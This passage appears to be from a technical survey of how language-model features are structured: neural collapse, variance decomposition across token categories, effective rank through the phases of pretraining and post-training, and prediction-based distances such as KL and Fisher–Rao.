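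Later in training, the features depend mainly on the unique numbers. Each input has a token that no other input uses, so the model can adjust each input's features independently, much as in the unconstrained model. The paper proves that if gradient descent reaches a global minimum, the features form a simplex. Without the rescaling, the features keep their meaning-based arrangement even at the end of training.

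The two theorems cover only the first step and the final state. The evidence for the period between them comes from simulations, which showed the same rise and fall as the transformers. The early stage therefore doesn't require attention or multiple layers.

This suggests that language models retain meaning because their training stops after at most a few passes over the data. But the comparison is rough, because the colour and shape experiment used all 800 inputs in every update. Its epoch 30 came after only 30 updates, while a language model receives many thousands. *Structure Before Collapse* leaves training on fresh data for future work.

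### Where the variance lies

Abrahao measured real language models and argues that most of their variation is useful. His analysis groups contexts by next token, then sorts the tokens into ten broad categories with a clustering algorithm. The total variance then splits into three parts:

$$\sum_c n_c\sigma_c^2+\sum_c n_c\|\mu_c-m_{k(c)}\|^2+\sum_k N_k\|m_k-\mu_G\|^2 .$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of times token $c$ occurs, $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance of its features, and $\mu_c$ is its class mean. Category $k$ has mean $m_k$ and contains $N_k$ occurrences, and $k(c)$ is the category of token $c$. The first term measures how much the contexts of one token differ, the second how much the tokens of one category differ, and the third how much the categories differ.

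| Model | Contexts of the same token (%) | Tokens in the same category (%) | Categories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million | 79.7 | 9.0 | 11.3 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 88.5 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8 | 3.6 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 84.7 | 7.9 | 7.4 |

Across the 14 models, apart from GPT-2 XL, the special case noted earlier, 79 to 91 percent of the variance was between contexts of the same token and 4 to 12 percent was between categories.

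Most of the difficulty in predicting a token also comes from choosing among tokens in the same category. In four models that Abrahao examined more closely, this choice accounted for 59 to 64 percent of the loss.

### Category structure during pretraining

In saved copies of the Pythia models from different points in training, the share of variance between categories stayed near 3 percent for the first 16 updates and rose sharply between updates 32 and 64. It peaked at 15 to 21 percent within the first 512 updates, then fell to around 6 percent between updates 4,000 and 32,000. In four of six model sizes, it later rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. In the 160-million-parameter model, for example, it rose from 6.5 to 11.4 percent by the end of training. The one-billion-parameter model showed no such recovery, and Abrahao has no explanation for this.

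Abrahao then repeated the analysis on OLMo-2, a one-billion-parameter model from another family, using four criteria fixed in advance. The share of variation between categories was 20.1 percent after about one billion training tokens, 8.3 percent after 21 billion, 12.4 percent after 1.3 trillion and 10.8 percent after four trillion. The results met three of the criteria. The fourth required the clustering of features by category to loosen by a factor of at least 1.3 from its tightest point early in training, but it loosened by a factor of 1.21.

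The early rise and fall in category structure resemble those in the models trained on artificial languages, but in those models, groups by meaning then gave way to tight clusters for each label. In Pythia, the share of variance between contexts of the same token grew from about 67 percent to more than 83 percent while the category structure weakened, which is the opposite of collapse. The category structure later recovered, so the decline wasn't permanent. A major difference in training limits the comparison: the models for the artificial languages trained on the same few inputs thousands of times, and the two results don't show what a language model would do if trained that way.

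### A lower limit on the spread

Abrahao argues theoretically that a model can't use context to choose between tokens unless its features vary. Suppose that a category contains only "tea" and "coffee". Let $q$ be the probability the model gives "tea", assuming that the next token is one of the two. This probability depends on the features only through their inner product with $u=w_{\text{tea}}-w_{\text{coffee}}$. If every context in the category had the same features, $q$ would always be the same, even when the text made one drink much more likely.

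Let $D$ be the average squared distance of the features in this category from their mean, let $\bar q$ be the average of $q$, and suppose that $u$ is no longer than $R$. Let $I$ be the information, in nats, that the context provides about the choice according to the model's own probabilities. Then

$$D\ \ge\ \frac{16\,\bar q(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\,I .$$

The proof has three steps:

1. The context can provide information only if $q$ varies, and a standard inequality gives $\operatorname{Var}(q)\ge\bar q(1-\bar q)\,I$.
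2. The function that turns a score difference into a probability has a slope of at most $\tfrac14$. The variance of the score difference is therefore at least $16\operatorname{Var}(q)$.
3. The score difference varies only because the features do, so its variance is at most $R^2D$.

For example, suppose $q$ is 0.9 in half of the contexts and 0.1 in the other half, so the context provides 0.37 nats of information. With $R=2$, the bound requires a spread of at least 0.37. The spread actually needed is 1.21, because the score differences must be 2.2 and −2.2.

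The proof covers only categories of two tokens. Abrahao conjectures a similar bound for larger categories, but expects its constant to be 10,000 to 100,000 times smaller for a category of about 500 tokens. Such a bound would show that some spread is necessary but give almost no information about how much.

The bound also concerns a different kind of collapse from NC1. Suppose all contexts before "tea" map to one point and all contexts before "coffee" map to another. The features have then collapsed completely by next token, yet the category containing both words still has enough spread to satisfy the bound. The bound rules out merging "tea" with "coffee", which neural collapse never does. Abrahao's title, *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, is therefore stronger than his theorem. The required spread also shrinks as the weights grow, so the theorem sets no minimum for the ratio of within-class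 to between-class variance.

### Testing the information account

Abrahao tested the idea in four models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with tokens grouped into 10, 20 or 50 clusters or by part of speech. In all 16 combinations of model and grouping, categories in which context provided more information had class means farther apart. The rank correlation was between 0.58 and 0.85, except with ten clusters, where it was as low as 0.39. Differences in how common the categories were, or in how many tokens they contained, did not explain the result.

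Part of this could be circular, since the same model supplies both the information estimate and the features. The most convincing tests are therefore the ones where Abrahao took the estimate from another source. With parts of speech as categories, the information estimated from one model predicted the spread of class means in another in all 12 pairings, with a median correlation of 0.76. Estimates based on word counts alone gave a similar result.

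In a more direct check, Abrahao measured the score difference for 286 pairs of tokens and found that its variance was above the lower limit for every pair. This result is less informative than it looks, because the limit is a theorem about those same scores and had to hold. The median variance was 21 times the limit, so the limit is far too loose to predict how much spread a model has.

The tests support the information account only for the distances between tokens in the same category, which make up 4 to 13 percent of the variance. The variance between contexts of the same token, by far the largest part, showed no relationship with Abrahao's measure of information. He describes this variance as stored context, but his theorem and correlations don't establish that.

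### What an average cosine can't show

Abrahao's paper also withdraws several claims from an earlier version, including that categories of tokens form a simplex. The evidence had been an average cosine of about −0.10 between ten category means, close to the ideal value of −0.111. A short calculation explains why this is not evidence. If $v_1,\dots,v_K$ are centred means, they add up to zero, so

$$0=\Big\|\sum_k v_k\Big\|^2=\sum_k\|v_k\|^2+\sum_{j\neq k}\langle v_j,v_k\rangle .$$

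If each has length $r$, the first sum is $Kr^2$, and the second is $K(K-1)r^2$ times the average cosine. The average cosine is therefore

$$-\frac{1}{K-1},$$

whatever the arrangement. Take four means in a line, two at 1 and two at −1. Two of the six pairs have a cosine of 1 and four have a cosine of −1, so the average is $-\tfrac13$. A regular tetrahedron has the same average, although here two pairs of classes have merged completely. Only the variation among the cosines can tell the two apart. Abrahao found that random groupings of the tokens matched the ideal average as well as his categories did, or better.

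He also withdrew these claims:

- **Improvement with size.** The 145-fold fall in variation depended on the scale of the features. A check using parts of speech had seemed to confirm it, but that check relied on the same measure.
- **Detection of unfamiliar text.** A detector based on distances to category means had appeared to rank familiar and unfamiliar documents correctly at least 91 percent of the time. But only about 500 common tokens had measured distances, and all others received a default value. Without the default, the figure fell to between 36 and 45 percent, worse than guessing.

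While preparing the new version, he also found that clustering random points with the same overall covariance reproduced most of the categories' apparent tightness. The categories had seemed hundreds of times tighter than random groupings of tokens, but the excess over the clustered random points was only 1.1 to 1.75 times.

The new theory doesn't predict a simplex for categories, because weight decay acts on the weight vector of every token. A category with many different tokens therefore incurs a larger penalty for the same average weight vector. Abrahao proves that, of two categories, the one with more distinct tokens gets the shorter average vector, regardless of how often those tokens occur. Larger categories tended to have shorter average vectors in all 24 combinations of model, vocabulary and grouping he checked.

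### Unfinished collapse or useful information

The remaining variance may instead be unfinished collapse, which larger models and longer training would gradually remove. Consistent with this, Wu and Papyan's measure of variability fell with model size and training, and small transformers approach the simplex after thousands of passes over unambiguous data. But the shares of variance in Abrahao's models didn't fall with size, and the variance between contexts of the same token grew through much of pretraining.

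The studies disagree partly because they define groups differently, so a model could collapse completely by one study's standard and not at all by another's. Wu and Papyan group contexts by the token that follows, so any difference between two contexts followed by "tea" counts as a failure to collapse. Zhao and colleagues group contexts by all the tokens that could follow, so they expect two contexts followed by "tea" to differ if the other tokens that could follow them differ. Abrahao's theorem groups tokens into categories, within which "tea" and "coffee" must stay distinct.

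A useful test would be to group contexts by the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token. If contexts with similar probabilities have similar features, most of the variation within "tea" reflects differences in what else might have come next. Researchers should measure this in the last layer, because features in the layer before it, which Abrahao measured, may also carry information that attention passes on to later positions.

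That test would show whether the variation changes the predictions, but not whether it improves them. To find out, researchers could remove the directions in which contexts of the same token vary most and measure the loss on new text. A sharp rise in loss would mean the model was using the variation, while little change would mean the variation was mostly unfinished collapse.

A controlled training experiment would give stronger evidence about the cause. Researchers could train identical models on artificial languages that differ only in how many tokens can follow each context, without repeating any training text. If ambiguity causes the variation, the variation should level off at a higher value in the more ambiguous languages and stay there however long training continues. If the models haven't finished collapsing, it should keep falling in every language.

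## How can compression be measured without clean classes?

Researchers use the word "compression" in at least three ways. In the study of neural collapse, it means that the spread within each class shrinks relative to the spread between classes. It can also mean that the features as a whole vary in fewer directions, whatever their labels. Finally, it can mean storing text in fewer bits. If a model gives the next token a probability $q$, a suitable coding scheme can store that token in about $-\log_2 q$ bits, so a token with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. The average loss, measured in bits, is therefore the average code length per token.

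Features can have little within-class spread and still use many directions, or the reverse. A perfectly collapsed classifier with 1,000 equally large classes has no within-class spread, but its class means form a simplex that uses 999 directions equally, so its features have an effective rank of 999. If a network instead placed all its features on one line with the classes thoroughly mixed, the features would use a single direction, but nearly all their variation would be within classes.

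### A regression on token numbers

In earlier work, He and Su found that each layer of an image classifier reduces separation fuzziness by about the same factor. In *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2024), they looked for a similar law in language models. When they treated next tokens as classes, fuzziness tended to fall with depth in the four models they checked, but it followed no clear law. They suspect that the large vocabulary and ambiguous contexts are the cause.

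A different measure gave a much clearer pattern. Every token in a vocabulary has an index number. For each layer, He and Su fitted a linear regression that predicts the number $x$ of the next token from the features, and computed the prediction residual:

$$\text{PR}_l=\frac{\sum(x-\hat x)^2}{\sum(x-\bar x)^2},\qquad \hat x=\langle w,h_l\rangle+b .$$

Here $\bar x$ is the average number. A residual of 1 means that the features are no help in predicting the number, and 0 means that a linear function predicts it exactly. In trained models,

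$$\text{PR}_l\approx\rho^{\,l-1}\,\text{PR}_1,\qquad 0<\rho<1 .$$

The law held in GPT-1, GPT-2, three generations of Llama, Mistral, several phi models, and two architectures that are not transformers, RWKV and Mamba. Every correlation the paper reports between layer number and the logarithm of the residual is −0.983 or stronger. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the pattern was clear after about 8,000 of 143,000 training steps. The pattern was noisy in BERT, even when the regression predicted masked words as BERT does, and absent in T5, which has separate networks for reading the input and generating the output.

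These correlations make the law look stronger than it is. In GPT-1, $\rho$ is about 0.993, so the residual falls by only about 7 percent from the first of its 12 layers to the last. Over such a small range, a residual that shrinks by a constant factor per layer traces almost the same line as one that shrinks by a constant amount.

A more basic weakness is that the regression treats token numbers as quantities. Suppose that four equally common tokens have perfectly collapsed features at the right, top, left and bottom corners of a square. A linear classifier can tell them all apart, but the residual depends on how we number them:

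| Numbers at right, top, left and bottom | Prediction residual |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.2 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0.8 |

Many tokenizers build their vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of fragments, so common fragments tend to get low token numbers. The residual may therefore partly measure how well the features predict whether the next token is common. When He and Su shuffled the numbers, the residual still tended to fall, but the law became much less clear. They also tried eight text collections and, for each model, normally reported the one with the strongest correlation. The law was also unclear when the collection was unsuitable.

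Trained lenses avoid the numbering problem. A lens is a linear map that converts one layer's features into a form the model's own final layer can read. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained one for every layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 models. Even at the first layer, the lens's top prediction matched the model's final prediction at roughly a fifth to a third of positions, and this share rose steadily with depth. The result supports gradual progress across layers, but not progress by a constant factor per layer.

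### Effective rank and spectrum decay

Effective rank requires neither classes nor token numbers. Let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the singular values of the total covariance matrix $\Sigma_T$, which are the variances along its main directions. Dividing each by their sum gives normalised values $p_i$, and

$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

Four equal values of 0.25 give an effective rank of 4. Values of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2, although the features still extend in four directions. Many papers call the measure RankMe, after *RankMe* (2022), which used it to predict how well image features learned without labels would work on new tasks.

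Some researchers normalise the feature matrix's singular values, whose squares are proportional to $\lambda_i$. If the singular values are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the version based on variances gives only 1.003. Results from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

Spectrum decay describes how quickly the variances shrink from one direction to the next. Researchers fit a power law,

$$\lambda_i\propto i^{-\alpha},$$

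where a larger $\alpha$ means that fewer directions dominate. In 1,000 dimensions, $\alpha=1$ puts 39 percent of the variance in the first ten directions and gives an effective rank of about 180. With $\alpha=2$, the first ten directions hold 94 percent and the effective rank is about 5. Effective rank can't exceed the number of features, whereas $\alpha$ doesn't depend on it directly, which makes $\alpha$ more suitable for comparing models of different widths.

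### Three phases of pretraining

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed both measures through the training of OLMo-2 models with one and seven billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. They ran 15,000 pieces of web text through each saved copy of a model and recorded the last layer's features at the final token of each piece. The loss fell almost steadily, but the geometry went through three phases:

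1. Collapse. While the learning rate was still increasing, the features shrank rapidly onto a few dominant directions. A seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model saved at step 1,000 produced text that repeated the same words over and over.
2. Expansion. The features spread into many more directions, and effective rank grew two- to threefold.
3. Compression. Variance became concentrated in the strongest directions again, and effective rank fell.

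The same sequence appeared in the middle layers. The seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) also reports that the effective dimension of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model dropped sharply, recovered, and then fell late in training.

The models' loss kept falling, so their code for text kept getting shorter even while their features were expanding. The compression phase is not neural collapse either, because effective rank ignores labels. Abrahao found that in fully trained Pythia models, most of the variance is still between contexts that share the same next token.

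Effective rank changes differently with depth. Lombardo and colleagues found that it rose over roughly the first fifth of a model's layers, then stayed fairly stable through the middle. In the last fifth or so, each layer's changes to the features became larger and used fewer directions.

### Memorisation and task performance

Li and colleagues compared five Pythia models with a lookup method to see what models learn in each phase. The method finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data and predicts the next token from what followed it there. About 72 percent of the matches were four tokens or shorter, so agreement with this method mainly shows that a model has learned which words follow short phrases.

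This agreement, measured on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, rose during the expansion phase, peaked near the end of expansion, and levelled off or fell slightly during compression. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both phases. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose mostly during compression, which Li and colleagues attribute to the model learning to use longer contexts.

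The timing fits their account but doesn't establish it. TriviaQA also requires knowledge of many facts, which a model could accumulate with more training. Any skill that appears late in training will coincide with the compression phase, whether or not the geometry contributes to that skill. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

They also reproduced the three phases in a small linear model trained with cross-entropy. This required two conditions: some classes had to be more common than others, and there had to be fewer features than classes. Without either one, the features expanded steadily and then levelled off. With both, training proceeded as follows:

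1. The common classes separated first, and the features and weights aligned along the same directions.
2. The features then spread out as the model became more confident about the common classes.
3. When the rare classes began to separate, there were no spare directions left. The model reused the existing ones, and the strongest grew fastest because each direction grows at a rate proportional to its strength.

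Language models meet both conditions. But the analysis assumes that learning from one input doesn't affect the features of another, and language models violate that assumption constantly.

### Opposite changes after pretraining

Developers usually train a language model further before releasing it. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rewards the model for correct answers that a program can check, such as answers to mathematics problems. Li and colleagues tracked effective rank through all three stages in Tülu 3.1, an eight-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1. It rose during fine-tuning and DPO, and fell during reinforcement learning.

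They connect the rise with closer fitting to the training examples and less robustness elsewhere. To test this, they took copies of an OLMo-2 model saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned them on a set of conversations. Copies with more pretraining had a lower loss on similar conversations but a higher loss on a different set. The copies differed in amount of pretraining as well as rank, so the experiment can't show that rank caused the lower robustness.

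Reinforcement learning made successful answers more reliable but less varied. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model after 2,400 training steps did better than the starting model when each had 16 attempts per problem, but worse when each had 256. To see how this can happen, suppose one model solves every problem 2 percent of the time. It will solve about 28 percent of the problems within 16 attempts and 99 percent within 256. A second model that solves half the problems 30 percent of the time and never solves the rest will solve about 50 percent in both cases, so it does better than the first with 16 attempts and worse with 256.

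### What a change in rank means

A fall in effective rank doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost information. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) compared three Qwen models before and after post-training. Effective rank in the later half of each network was 12 to 19 percent lower afterwards. But when the models read sequences from an unfamiliar random process with hidden states, simple probes could still recover the probabilities of those states from the features almost as well as before post-training.

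In other cases, a fall in effective rank does reflect a loss. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) fine-tuned a language model on time series. The effective rank of the model's features on ordinary text dropped from about 165 to 25, and the model got worse at predicting text.

A high rank does not always indicate better performance either. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) reports that models pretrained with higher learning rates had higher effective ranks and later scored better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But in Li and colleagues' models, performance improved while rank fell. Rank is therefore more useful for comparing similar models at the same stage than as a general score.

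It also matters whether rank is measured on the features or the weights. *GRRR* (2026) found that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning hardly changed the singular values of the weight matrices. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) shows why this stability is a poor guide to the model's behaviour. Random changes equal in size to the real post-training changes altered the effective rank of a small Qwen model's weights by only 0.5 percent, but they cut the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 59.5 percent to between 4 and 6 percent.

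Directions with little variance can matter too. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten feature directions with the most variance, a one-billion-parameter Pythia model's accuracy on SciQ fell from 83.8 to 22.5 percent, slightly worse than guessing among four answers. Removing the highest-variance directions instead had little effect, so most of the useful information evidently lay outside them.

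### Distances between predictions

A more direct approach is to ask whether contexts with similar features also lead to similar predictions. Researchers often compare two sets of next-token probabilities, $p$ and $q$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p_t\ln\frac{p_t}{q_t},$$

which is zero only if they are identical. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, calculated a symmetric version for pairs of Wikipedia passages in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with seven or eight billion parameters. At each layer, they checked whether pairs with more different predictions also had features that were farther apart.

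When every passage ended in a full stop, both the distances and the angles between features at that full stop became better guides to the predictions in deeper layers. At positions where the tokens differed, only angles became a consistent guide, in roughly the last third of the layers. Straight-line distances between these features had little or no positive relationship with the predictions, because the feature vectors also differed in length.

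Haim and McNamee then altered the features while the models answered questions such as which month comes six months after May. In the late layers, turning the final token's features towards the average direction for another month, without changing their length, shifted the answer. Changing only the length had almost no effect. This is partly because these models rescale each feature vector before scoring the tokens, which removes differences in overall length. Variance measured before that step can therefore include differences that do not affect the prediction.

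Even a distance between scores can be misleading. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, gives the example of "She poured the milk into the", where "cup" and "glass" are both likely. Let $\delta_t$ be the change in the score of token $t$, after subtracting the average change over all $V$ tokens. The squared distance between the old and new scores is

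$$D=\frac1V\sum_{t<t'}(\delta_t-\delta_{t'})^2,$$

while the KL divergence for small changes is approximately

$$F=\frac12\sum_{t<t'}p_t\,p_{t'}\,(\delta_t-\delta_{t'})^2 .$$

$D$ weights all pairs of tokens equally, but $F$ gives most weight to pairs of likely tokens. Suppose "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of 0.5. Raising one token's score by 0.5 and lowering the other's by 0.5 gives $D=0.5$ and $F=0.125$, and the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27. The same change to two very unlikely tokens also gives $D=0.5$, but leaves the prediction almost unchanged.

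Xu tested this in ten models with up to eight billion parameters by removing what was distinctive about each context along the 5 percent of directions that the final linear layer amplifies least. On average, the scores moved less than after random changes of the same length, but the predictions changed several times as much. This varied a lot between texts, and the predictions changed more than after random changes in only 47 to 68 percent of them. Still, the results show a risk in compressing a model by dropping its weakest directions, because in every model, removing them from the final layer raised the loss more than removing random ones.

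### Changing coordinates without changing predictions

Feature distances also depend on coordinates that the model's predictions don't determine. For example, if the features have variance shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 along four directions, we can stretch the three weak directions by a factor of about 9.8 and shrink the matching weights by the same factor without changing any prediction. All four directions then have equal variance, and the effective rank rises from 1.2 to 4. This problem affects comparisons within one training run less than comparisons between separately trained models, whose coordinates may differ for no functional reason.

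Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, therefore measures distances between predictions instead. The Fisher–Rao distance,

$$d(p,q)=2\arccos\sum_t\sqrt{p_tq_t},$$

ranges from zero for identical probabilities to $\pi$ for predictions with no possible tokens in common. Picozzi ranked pairs of contexts from most to least similar in ten models of different designs. The average correlation between models was 0.88 for distances between predictions, compared with 0.62 for distances between features in the middle layer and 0.61 in the last. Some of this gap is to be expected, because training pushes all the models towards similar predictions but leaves them free to use different features.

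The same geometry can also convert a small change in features, $\Delta h$, into a change in the prediction:

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta h^\top G\,\Delta h .$$

The matrix $G$ depends on the context. For the vector that enters the final linear layer, it is

$$G=W^\top\big(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)W .$$

In 99 tests across 11 models, the actual change was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the predicted one, with a median ratio of 1.000. The approximation holds only for small changes, so it can't replace a direct comparison when two contexts have very different features.

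### Matching the measure to the question

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Do contexts with the same next token have similar features? | NC1, or the share of variance within tokens |
| How many directions do the features use? | Effective rank, or spectrum decay for models of different widths |
| How early in the network can we read off the prediction? | The accuracy of a trained lens at each layer |
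| Do two contexts lead to similar predictions? | KL divergence or Fisher–Rao distance |
| How much would a small change in the features alter the prediction? | The matrix $G$ |
| How compactly can the model encode text? | Loss in bits per byte on new text |

The table omits the prediction residual because its value depends on how the vocabulary is numbered. Haim and McNamee and Picozzi compared contexts without grouping them by next token, so their results don't show how much of the variation among contexts with the same next token affects predictions.
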